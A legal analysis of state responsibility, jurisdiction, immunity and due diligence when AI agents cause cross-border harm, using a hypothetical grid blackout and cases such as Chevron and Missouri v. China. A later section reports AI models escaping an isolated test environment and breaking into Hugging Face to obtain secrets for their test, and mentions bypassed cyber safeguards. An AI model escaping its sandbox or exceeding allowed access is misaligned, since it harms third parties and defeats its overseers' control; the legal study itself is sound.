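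For environmental damage, Rome II lets the victim choose between the law of the place where the damage occurred and the law of the place where the polluter acted, but it has no such option for AI. If legislators added one, B's victims could use whichever country's law was stricter. An outage across five countries would still normally bring five different laws into the case.

### The judgment and the evidence

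Suppose the family sues in B and the court there accepts jurisdiction. The family will need the developer's logs, and B's court can't send anyone to A to seize them. If A is the United States, a federal statute, Section 1782, lets the family ask the federal court in the district where the developer is located to order it to hand over documents. The judge has discretion to refuse, and the developer will probably object that the documents contain trade secrets. A Chinese developer would be harder to investigate, because Chinese law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval.

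The company may also take no part in the case, and B's court can then give a default judgment against it. Such a judgment may be easy to win but impossible to enforce abroad. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), about 200 people exposed to asbestos at a Texas factory had won a default judgment against an English mining group. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce it, largely because the parent company had neither been present in the United States nor accepted the Texas court's jurisdiction.

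### Collecting the money

If the company has a bank account or data centre in B, B's courts can order it seized. Otherwise the family must ask a court in a place where the company has assets to enforce B's judgment. Without a treaty, international law imposes no general duty to do so. Most American states have laws under which their courts enforce foreign money judgments unless a specified exception applies, such as fraud or an unfair court system. These laws do not cover fines, so they would help the family but not a regulator in B that had fined the company.

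The Chevron litigation is the best-known failure at this stage. In 1993, residents of Ecuador's Amazon region sued the American oil company Texaco in New York over pollution. As in the Bhopal case, the American courts dismissed the claims, after Texaco agreed to be sued in Ecuador. Chevron acquired Texaco in 2001 and lost in an Ecuadorian court in 2011. Appeals left the award at about $9.5 billion, but Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador for the claimants to seize.

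Chevron then sued the claimants' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, in New York. In 2014 Judge Lewis Kaplan found that Donziger's team had secretly written a supposedly neutral expert's report and had promised the Ecuadorian judge $500,000 to sign a judgment the team had drafted. Kaplan barred Donziger and the claimants' representatives from enforcing the judgment in the United States, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2016. Donziger denies the bribery, and Chevron had paid the main witness to the alleged bribe. But Kaplan also had documentary evidence, including passages in the judgment that matched the team's unfiled internal papers. The claimants also tried to enforce the judgment in Canada, where an appeals court held in 2018 that they could not take the assets of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary to pay the parent's debt.

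The case shows how thoroughly a rich defendant can investigate how its opponents won, though it gives no reason to think that American courts would reject an honest judgment from B. Claims against an AI developer will depend heavily on experts who reconstruct what the model did, so the family's lawyers would have to keep their dealings with any court-appointed expert beyond suspicion. They would also need to sue whichever company in the developer's corporate group holds the assets.

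Governments drew up the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention to make enforcement more predictable. A court in one member country must enforce a civil judgment from another if the judgment meets one of the convention's tests, and may refuse only on listed grounds, such as fraud or inadequate notice. The convention took effect in 2023 and binds the EU and the United Kingdom, among others. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Enforcement against developers in these two leading AI countries therefore still depends on national law and any other treaties that apply.

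Even if A and B both joined, the convention might not help the family. For death, injury and damage to physical property, the relevant test requires the act that directly caused the harm to have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The company ran its test in A, so a judgment from B would seem to fail. The family could reply that the decisive commands ran on the grid's own computers in B. This argument is reasonable but untested. A judgment could pass a different test if the company argued its case in B without contesting jurisdiction. The convention also excludes privacy and defamation claims, which smaller AI incidents are more likely to produce, and lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages.

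### State immunity

State immunity limits lawsuits against A, even though A may look like a better defendant than a company that can't pay $40 billion. Under this rule, the courts of one state generally may not judge another state or seize its property. The rule once had almost no exceptions, but most states now allow lawsuits over a foreign government's commercial acts and over some deaths, injuries and property damage in the state where the court sits.

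In American law, an act is commercial if a private party could do the same thing, whatever the government's purpose. A government that buys boots for its army is acting commercially. A regulator that allows a dangerous test, as in variant 2, is not, because only governments regulate. Variant 3 is less clear, because A's military had commissioned the model under a contract. American courts would ask whether the victims' claim was based on that contract, and a judge could well decide that it was based on the test instead.

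The exception for harm on the court's territory seems to fit a blackout better, but it is narrow in the two leading AI countries. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls. An American appeals court dismissed the case because part of the wrong had taken place abroad, where the operation was planned and the spyware sent. *China’s Covid Countersuit*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that China's immunity law also requires the foreign state's act to have occurred in China. England's Court of Appeal took a broader view in 2024 and let two Bahraini dissidents sue Bahrain over spyware on their laptops in Britain, though that ruling may not be final. If B followed the American approach, A would be immune when an agent was launched from its territory, even if its own army had launched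 it.

A foreign state would not lose its immunity because many people had died. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts, and that the gravity of the crimes did not remove that immunity.

### Missouri v. China

Missouri's lawsuit over COVID-19 tested how far a victim can get in suing a foreign state. On 21 April 2020 the US state sued nine Chinese defendants, including the national government, the Communist Party and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* lists Missouri's four claims: that the defendants had created a public nuisance, carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, allowed the virus to spread and hoarded protective equipment such as masks.

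Judge Stephen Limbaugh dismissed the whole case in July 2022 on grounds of immunity. In January 2024 a divided appeals court revived only the hoarding claim. The court treated hoarding masks as commercial because private companies can do it too, and it accepted that Missouri had sufficiently alleged a direct effect in the United States. The claims that failed are the ones most like a claim against A, which would also concern a dangerous activity that a government ran or tolerated on its own territory. The grid case has no obvious equivalent to the hoarding.

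China refused to deliver the court papers, as an international convention allows when a state considers that delivery would infringe its sovereignty. Missouri had to send them to most of the defendants through diplomatic channels, and none of the nine appeared. Just before the trial, Missouri changed the basis of its claim from tort to antitrust law, which allows triple damages. Limbaugh entered a default judgment on 7 March 2025. He accepted an expert's estimate that the hoarding would cost Missouri $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, added about $123 million for protective equipment, and tripled the total to about $24.5 billion. Interest runs at 3.91% a year, or nearly $1 billion (Lieb, 2025, *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion*).

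The judgment is weak evidence of what China did. American law requires satisfactory evidence even when a foreign state does not appear in court, but Limbaugh accepted Missouri's evidence because nobody had contradicted it. He did not discuss how to separate the effects of hoarding from those of other causes, such as Missouri's own late stay-at-home order. A press release from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Hanaway Advances Toward Securing Missouri’s Historic $24 Billion Judgment*, describes it as a judgment for "unleashing and worsening" the pandemic, although the appeals court had barred the claims about the outbreak itself.

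The Independent's *Missouri plans to seize assets to make China pay* (2025) reported that Missouri's attorney general at the time threatened to seize Chinese-owned assets, including farmland. In November 2025 his successor, Catherine Hanaway, asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants, which has to happen before any seizure. But a state's property has its own immunity, which is broader than the state's immunity from lawsuits. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains that Missouri can take only property that the defendants themselves own and, from these six, only property that they used for the hoarding. That rules out a private Chinese company's farmland and almost certainly the Chinese government's US Treasury bonds. Mississippi, which won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion in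 November 2025, faces the same obstacle.

The Wuhan city government, the virology institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences responded by suing Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court in April 2025. The court formally accepted the case in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026), and the claimants want about $53 billion. The law professor William Dodge said in St. Louis Public Radio's *China’s lawsuit makes Missouri’s $25 billion COVID judgment even harder to collect* (2025) that neither suit "has a prayer of being enforced". But Chinese law lets courts reduce a foreign country's immunity if that country has given China less immunity than Chinese law provides. If American courts let Missouri seize protected Chinese property, China could therefore go after American property in China, including property unconnected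 to Missouri.

On 31 August 2026 the province of Hubei, where Wuhan lies, and the Academy of Sciences asked the American court to set the judgment aside. *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026), from the Epoch Times, a Chinese-language outlet hostile to Beijing, reports that they argued the court had no power over them and had interfered in foreign affairs. Missouri answered that they were too late. By early November 2026 there was no public sign of a ruling on the request or of any seizure of Chinese property.

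### Diplomatic protection and market access

B's government can itself make a claim against another state for a wrong done to one of B's nationals. This is called diplomatic protection. Immunity does not block the claim, because B makes it through diplomacy or before an international court. In the Bhopal case, by contrast, India sued a company in national courts and made no claim against the United States.

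In diplomatic protection, the claim legally belongs to the state. The International Court of Justice confirmed in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) that a state may decide whether to protect a national. B could drop the claim in exchange for a trade deal, and international law would not clearly require it to give the families any compensation it received.

Before B can bring a claim on behalf of the injured families, they must normally try A's courts. In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed an exception for people who had no relevant connection with the accused state when they were injured, and gave the fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident as an example. The families in B would fit this exception well, but B must still show that A broke an international obligation, and an accident at a private company doesn't prove that. B would also need A's consent to take the case to the International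 Court of Justice. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and China has given none, so B would probably have to negotiate, as states have done after some space and nuclear accidents.

B has more direct leverage over a company that wants to do business there. Without having to show that A broke any rule, it can require foreign developers to accept the jurisdiction of its courts and to keep insurance or a deposit in B from which victims can collect. The EU's AI Act already requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but this requirement gives regulators a point of contact and does not set aside money for victims.

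Such pressure worked quickly in Brazil. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had defied court orders and closed its Brazilian office. To secure payment of X's fines, the court also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a separate company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. X appointed a legal representative and paid about $5 million in fines, and the court lifted the block in October. The claimants against Chevron, by contrast, had spent years in litigation without reaching the assets of even a wholly owned subsidiary. Freezing Starlink's accounts was effective partly because the Brazilian court ignored the separation between companies that the Canadian judges had respected, which is a reason to be cautious about copying it.

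Market access gives B little leverage if its market is small or the developer does not operate there. The home state may also respond with trade pressure on the company's behalf. In variant 5 of the grid case, the thieves who run the stolen model from D have no licence to lose. If B imposes its conditions only after the blackout, it can still protect people from future accidents, but the company may leave the market rather than pay $40 billion for the blackout.

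## When a company's AI counts as an act of its state

Under international law, B can hold A responsible only for what A itself has done or failed to do. If the blackout counts as A's own act, B has a fairly simple case, because shutting down a foreign power grid and killing 2,000 people would very probably violate B's sovereignty, however careful A's officials had been. If it counts only as the company's act, B has to show a separate failure by A's authorities. Lawyers apply the rules of attribution in the Articles on State Responsibility to decide whose act it was.

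### The rules of attribution

Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do in their official role is an act of the state. Organs include the army, ministries, courts, regulators and local councils, and a junior official counts as much as a minister. Article 5 adds people and companies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. The state answers for how the firm's guards treat prisoners, but not for the firm's unpaid catering bills. Under Article 7, the conduct of both groups still counts as the state's even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders while acting in their official role.

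Article 8 covers private people and companies that act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state had no part in at the time but later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Control has caused the most argument. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and armed them and helped choose their targets. The court held that the United States had itself broken international law, including by arming the rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. But it did not treat the rebels' killings of civilians as American acts. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which the killings took place.

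In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), a case about the war in Bosnia, the appeals judges of a United Nations criminal tribunal proposed a looser test, under which "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. A state has overall control if it finances or equips the group and also helps plan its military activity in general, even if it does not direct each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later approval.

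The International Court of Justice rejected the looser test for state responsibility in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, which killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found no proof that Serbia had instructed or effectively controlled the massacre, so it did not treat the killings as Serbia's act. It did find that Serbia had breached its own duty to try to prevent genocide. A claimant before that court would still have to meet the effective control test.

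A state can be responsible for acts it did not control if it later adopts them as its own. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice found in 1980 that the seizure itself was not an act of Iran, because no one had shown that the militants were acting for the state. But after the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, had approved the occupation and announced that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah. The court treated the occupation from that point as Iran's act and the militants as its agents.

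### The five variants of the grid case

In variant 1, where nobody in A's government knew of the danger, the outage is not A's act because the company is not a state organ, has no governmental powers and received no instructions from A. The outage could still become A's act under Article 11 if A later adopted it as its own. An apology or an offer of money to the victims would not amount to adoption, but A would adopt the outage if its president told B that the grid would stay off until B made a trade concession.

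Variant 2 has the same result, though A's position is worse. The regulator is an organ of A, so its decision to let the test go ahead is an act of A. The outage is still the company's act, because permitting a known danger does not amount to directing what happens. B's better claim would be that A failed to prevent harm by a private company. The answer would change if the regulator had run the test itself. Several governments now have institutes that test AI models, and if an agent escaped during such a test, Article 4 would apply directly.

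Variant 3 depends on who ran the test. If A's soldiers ran it, Article 7 makes the outage A's act even if they broke every safety rule. If the company ran it under contract, B must rely on Article 8. Under the International Law Commission's official commentary, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state that gives a private party lawful instructions generally does not take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it.

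An order to build a logistics model would therefore not make the blackout A's act. If the military had ordered a model that could disable power grids, and its officers had approved a live test against foreign networks, B could reasonably argue that the outage was incidental to the task. On the facts of variant 3, with no evidence that the military directed the test, the outage is probably not A's act.

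In variant 4, the people who altered the published model and ran it were in C. A did not direct them, and the company itself decided to publish the weights. C is responsible for the outage itself only if those people were its officials or acted under its instructions or control, or if C later endorsed what they did. In variant 5, the outage is D's act if D's intelligence service stole the model, but not if the thieves were ordinary criminals who rented an office in D. The theft gives B no grounds to attribute the outage to A.

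### Contracts and shareholdings

Real companies often have closer ties to their governments than the company in variant 1. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such a contract can support attributing the work that the government specifies to the state, but not everything else the supplier does.

Buying a model can be wrongful in itself. Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that an army's decision to develop or buy an AI system is already an act of the state. If the army buys a weapon without checking it properly, and the weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, the state may be in breach before anyone uses it. In variant 3, B could look for a similar failure in how A's military chose and supervised its supplier. B would still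 need to identify an obligation that applied to the purchase, and most of the obligations Boutin discusses come from the laws of war and human rights law.

The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and some governments own companies outright. The Commission treats even a wholly state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. A could therefore own 60% of the developer without being responsible for the blackout. But A would be responsible, whatever the size of its stake, if its representatives on the board voted to test the model on B's grid and the company was acting on A's instructions.

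B might also argue that the company depends so heavily on A that it is in effect an organ of the state. The International Court of Justice accepts this argument in principle, but only for a group that is completely dependent on the state and has no real autonomy. Anthropic would be hard to describe that way. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that after the company failed to agree on new contract terms with the Pentagon, the defence secretary moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

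### The American order to suspend two models

In June 2026 the US government showed how much power it has over an AI company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

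The government worried that a tester had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which were meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June the department eased some restrictions on Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report that by then the company had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones.

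The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted all foreigners. These doubts do not affect attribution, because an order from the Commerce Department is an act of the United States even if American law did not allow it.

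Foreign customers' loss of access is also attributable to the United States under Article 8, because the government directed Anthropic to cut them off and the company did so. The United States did not necessarily break international law, since states may generally restrict exports unless they have agreed otherwise.

A state's power to suspend a model does not make everything the model does an act of that state. If Fable had broken into a foreign hospital in July, the victim would have had to show that American officials had instructed or controlled the break-in, not just that they could have switched the model off.

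The argument is slightly harder to make for a government that has examined and cleared a model. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said the government itself assesses the risks of frontier models, according to S&P Global. Such statements could help an injured state prove what officials knew and could have prevented, but they would not prove that officials chose what a model did next.

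In late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners the administration had approved. In July, OpenAI named Sol as one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The government had influenced who outside the company could use the model, but OpenAI set up the test, so on the public evidence the break-in was not an act of the United States.

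### An AI system as a state's agent

Some lawyers find attribution easy when a state runs the AI system itself, since Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility already covers what its army does with any other equipment. Boutin sees a difficulty, because the Articles refer throughout to the conduct of human beings, alone or in groups. If an AI agent acts on its own and its operator has no real influence over the result, it may be unclear which human conduct caused the breach.

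Boutin bases attribution on decisions people made before the system acted. An air defence system in automatic mode may fire within seconds, leaving its operator no real chance to intervene, so she looks to the commanders who decided to switch it on and the officials who set the limits within which it could fire. She does the same for systems that recommend targets faster than an operator can check them. The operator's approval may be a formality, so she bases attribution on the decision to buy and deploy a system that works that way.

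Future systems might act so independently that even these decisions seem too remote. Suppose A's intelligence service tells an agent to gather B's economic statistics, and three days later the agent disables B's grid for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Boutin considers treating the agent itself as acting under the state's instructions or control, as a human contractor might. Article 7 could then cover the agent's conduct even when it disobeyed. She is wary of this because treating software as an independent agent lends support to the idea that AI systems should have legal personality.

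That step seems unnecessary. A's officers launched the agent and gave it access to foreign networks, and running it was their conduct throughout, just as firing a missile is still a state's conduct if the guidance system fails. As Boutin notes, state responsibility does not generally require intent or fault, though particular obligations may. The agent's unpredictability may therefore help A argue that it did not breach an obligation that depends on intent or care, but it does not help A argue that somebody else disabled the grid.

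Giving the software an official title would not change much either. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. If Diella treated a foreign bidder unfairly, a claimant could rely on Rama's conduct without having to prove that a computer program can be an organ of Albania.

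When a private company runs an agent, the comparison with a missile supports treating the agent's conduct as the company's, but B would still have to connect the company with A.

### What "nation of origin" can mean

The Articles on State Responsibility have no concept of a model's nation of origin, though people who want a simple rule may suggest that this nation should answer for the model. The possible tests of origin also often point to different countries. Suppose the developer in A trained its model at home, but the model ran on computers in C in variant 4 and in D in variant 5.

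| Possible test | Variant 4: altered open model | Variant 5: stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is incorporated | A | A |
| Where the developer trained the model | A | A |
| Where someone last altered the model | C | A, unless the thieves altered it |
| Where the servers running it are | C | D |
| Which state's officials ran or directed it | None, unless C was involved | None, unless D or another state was involved |

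A company's place of incorporation is easy to check, but the company can choose it for tax reasons, and it doesn't show who used the model. The training site is more closely connected to the danger, but a developer can spread one training run over data centres in several countries. The location of the servers is a poor guide to who operates the model, because anyone can rent computers abroad. The thieves in variant 5, for example, could move their model from D to another country in an afternoon.

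Alteration seems the fairest test for variant 4, but someone would have to decide how much is enough. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act address a similar question. They suggest treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning, or further training to change a model's behaviour, can remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power. By this measure, the model in variant 4 would probably still come from A, even though the person in C had made it dangerous.

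While investigating the July break-in, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. Z.ai had published the weights, so it had no part in running the model. If GLM-5.2 had damaged a European bank's computers while Hugging Face was using it, it would have made little sense to blame China just because the model's developer is Chinese. The relevant conduct would have been an American company's use of its own equipment.

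Other areas of law choose a country for their own purposes. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, even if neither the person nor the technology leaves California. Space law lets an injured state claim compensation from any of several "launching states". Governments could agree on a similar rule for AI and make A pay whenever a model from A caused harm. This would create a new duty to pay without establishing that A had committed the act. Under the existing rules, only the last row of the table settles attribution, and in both variants B may be unable to attribute the attack to any state.

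### Identification and the Hugging Face break-in

B has to find out what happened before it can apply any of these rules. Investigators may need to identify the model, who ran it, and the operator's links with a government. In variant 5 they have identified only the model. Even a complete identification, as in variant 1, does not settle attribution.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much of this a victim may be able to work out in the first days. The company announced it on 16 July 2026. The attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's systems, taken credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. By the time the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, and it seemed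 to be built on a tool for security research.

They did not know which model was behind the attack. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open model running on private computers. The agents had worked from many short-lived virtual machines and received commands through public services, which made their origin harder to trace. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). He was right, but a government's hackers might also have had a sophisticated agent.

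OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. As Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI had asked them to attempt difficult attacks in an isolated test environment. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get secret information that would help with the test. Delangue accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. For five days, the public evidence had been consistent with a crime, an intelligence operation or an accident.

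Even OpenAI needed longer to establish the details. In July it attributed the break-in to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identified the main cause as an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release. By then OpenAI had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings and worked with the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an independent assessment.

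A state under attack may not get such help. OpenAI could compare Hugging Face's account with its own records because it had run the agents itself. The developer in variant 4 or 5 would have no records of what strangers did with a copy of its model on their own computers. It might confirm that the model was its own, but that would direct suspicion towards A without revealing anything about the attackers in C or D. If B retaliated then, it could easily hit the wrong country.

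### Whether the control test is too strict

Under the effective control test, a government can benefit from a company's risky work without answering for what goes wrong. It can buy the models, protect the company from foreign regulators and boast of its lead in AI, while leaving every dangerous decision to private managers. The judges in *Tadić* worried that states would act through others and then disown them. Awn Al-Khasawneh, the vice-president of the International Court of Justice, similarly objected in his *Bosnian Genocide* dissent that requiring control of each operation let states carry out criminal policies through surrogates, at least where the state and its surrogates shared the criminal aim.

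The usual reply is that a looser test would make states responsible for all private conduct. Every large company uses public roads, obeys regulators and pays taxes, and many have government contracts. If such ties were enough, the United States would answer for most of what its technology industry does abroad. Governments would also have a reason to avoid such ties. If the power to suspend Fable 5 made the United States responsible for everything the model did, its safest legal course would be to give up that power, but B would want the United States to keep it.

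This reply succeeds against a test based on benefit or regulatory power, but it exaggerates the effect of *Tadić*. Overall control requires the state to help plan the group's activities as well as support the group. If a court extended that test to companies, the test might cover a laboratory whose research programme A's military had helped to write. That might change the result in some versions of variant 3, but it would not affect variant 1 or 2. Al-Khasawneh's objection also applies poorly to an accident, because A and the company had no shared plan to harm B.

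The strict test can leave victims without compensation, even though a state remains responsible for its own failures. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the massacre, but awarded no compensation because nobody had proved that Serbia could have stopped it. B could face the same problem in variant 2. A would owe full reparation for the $40 billion in losses if the outage were its own act. But if B can show only that the regulator should have intervened, A will argue that the company might have gone ahead anyway.

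## The state's duty to prevent harm from its territory

In variant 2 of the grid case, A's regulator let the test go ahead knowing that the model might break into outside systems. The blackout is still the company's act, but a state can also breach an obligation by failing to act. If A's officials had a duty to restrain the company and failed to do so, A itself has committed a wrong.

Lawyers judge such omissions by the standard of due diligence. A has to make a reasonable effort to prevent the harm, and it does not break the law merely because the effort fails. To prove a breach, B would normally have to show that:

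- the company's activity created a risk of significant harm to B;
- A knew of the risk or should have known of it (lawyers call the latter constructive knowledge);
- A had the legal and practical capacity to reduce the risk;
- A failed to take measures that one could reasonably expect from a government in its position.

To get compensation, B must also show that A's failure caused the loss.

### Warships, fumes and mines

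During the American Civil War, Britain was neutral, but private shipyards in the Liverpool area built warships for the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. The US minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, repeatedly warned the British government. According to *The Alabama Arbitration*, an old history of the dispute, one warning on 18 February 1862 concerned a ship supposedly meant for the Italian government, although the Italian consul in Liverpool knew nothing about her. She became the Confederate cruiser *Florida*. Another ship, known at first only as number 290, left Liverpool that July before the authorities could carry out an order to detain her. She took on guns near the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured and destroyed 70 American vessels, according to Dipublico's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)*.

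In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to send the American claims to five arbitrators. They also agreed that the arbitrators would apply the rule that a neutral must use due diligence to stop anyone from fitting out a warship in its territory if it has reasonable ground to believe that the ship will fight a friendly country. The award of 14 September 1872, printed in the London Gazette, held that a neutral owes diligence "in exact proportion" to the risks that its failure would create for the warring sides. The arbitrators found that Britain had failed over the *Alabama* because it took no effective action on the American warnings until too late, and that the weakness of its domestic law was no excuse. The British arbitrator refused to sign the award but agreed, for his own reasons, that Britain had failed over this ship.

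The arbitrators cleared Britain of responsibility for several Confederate cruisers, including the *Georgia* and the *Sumter*. They also cleared it over the *Shenandoah*'s departure from London, but held it responsible for what the ship did after secretly taking on recruits in Melbourne. They ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold, but refused to add the cost of chasing the cruisers or the future earnings that American shipowners had lost. The award is a weaker precedent because Britain accepted the rule for this arbitration but denied that it had been law during the war.

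The *Trail Smelter* arbitration extended the idea to pollution. A private company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into the US state of Washington, where it damaged crops and trees. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the harm done before 1932 and to let arbitrators decide the rest. In 1938 they awarded the United States another $78,000. They refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because that loss was too remote. In 1941 they ordered the smelter to monitor and limit its emissions, and held that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another. That rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence was "clear and convincing". Canada had already accepted by treaty that it would pay for damage, so the arbitrators didn't ask whether its officials had been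 careless.

The main question in the *Corfu Channel* case was whether Albania knew about mines in its waters. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines there, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. It refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because a foreign government can seldom get direct evidence. The court found that Albania had watched the strait so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn approaching ships of mines it knew about, and set compensation at £843,947. Albania settled the debt only in the 1990s.

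The court also unanimously found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines from Albanian waters without permission three weeks after the explosions, though it ordered no payment for this. Britain had argued that it needed the mines as evidence. If B's security service broke into a data centre in A to seize the developer's logs, A could cite this part of the judgment even if A had been at fault first.

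### Assessing the risk in advance

A state can breach its duties before anyone has suffered harm. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina without first informing the two countries' joint river commission, which a treaty required it to do. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate. But Argentina failed to prove that the one mill in operation had polluted the river unlawfully, so the Court declared the breach but awarded no compensation, and the mill stayed open.

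The court also held that a state has not used due diligence if it allows a project that may cause significant cross-border harm without assessing the environmental effects. In 2015 it found Costa Rica in breach for building a road beside a border river without such an assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm.

The International Law Commission set out similar duties in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from the Articles on State Responsibility it finished the same year. The prevention articles require a state to license a hazardous activity, assess the danger to other countries, notify those likely to suffer from an accident and consult them about precautions. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, note that "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious.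 The articles cover activities even when the probability of disaster is low.

Governments have not turned the prevention articles into a treaty, and some of their details go beyond customary law. They are also hard to apply to AI agents, because an escaped agent could reach almost any country, whereas Uruguay knew which neighbour its mills might affect. A government could hardly consult every country before each test, but it could license the riskiest tests and publish a summary of the danger.

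### The climate opinion

In a July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice explained how the duty applies to greenhouse gases, many of which come from private companies. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the opinion, which all fifteen judges adopted, is persuasive but not binding. The court said that states must use "all the means at [their] disposal" to prevent significant environmental harm, including laws, administrative procedures and enforcement for both private and public operators. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) concludes from the opinion that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately.

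A state must do more to prevent harm that is more likely or more serious, and rich states with strong institutions must do more than poor ones. A state must also look for the scientific information it needs to judge the risk. The International Court of Justice expects a state to use readily available technology that would reduce the danger. This would count against A if a few network restrictions could have kept the model away from B's grid.

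Under the opinion, a state that neglects its duty may be in breach even if no one proves what damage followed, but compensation requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. An injured state would have to connect the damage first to climate change and then to a particular state's failure to meet its duty, so the opinion doesn't make every large emitter liable for every flood. According to DAC Beachcroft's *A starting point, but not the final word*, one state could have to pay another if these conditions were met. Causation is in one respect easier to prove in the grid case than for climate damage, because investigators can trace the blackout to one model and one company.

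### The argument for AI

An argument that home states must control dangerous AI can run as follows:

1. A state must make reasonable efforts to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states.
2. This duty covers private companies.
3. It covers harm done through software.
4. Testing or releasing some AI agents creates a risk of such harm.
5. The home state knows this or should know it.
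6. The home state could reduce the risk by reasonable measures and has failed to take them.

If all six premises are true when the harm occurs, the state has breached its duty. The older cases establish that states have this duty and that it can cover private companies, since the shipyards, the smelter and the pulp mills were all private. After 2026 it is hard to deny that some AI agents are dangerous. The dispute is mainly about whether the rule covers software, what a government could have known and which measures were reasonable.

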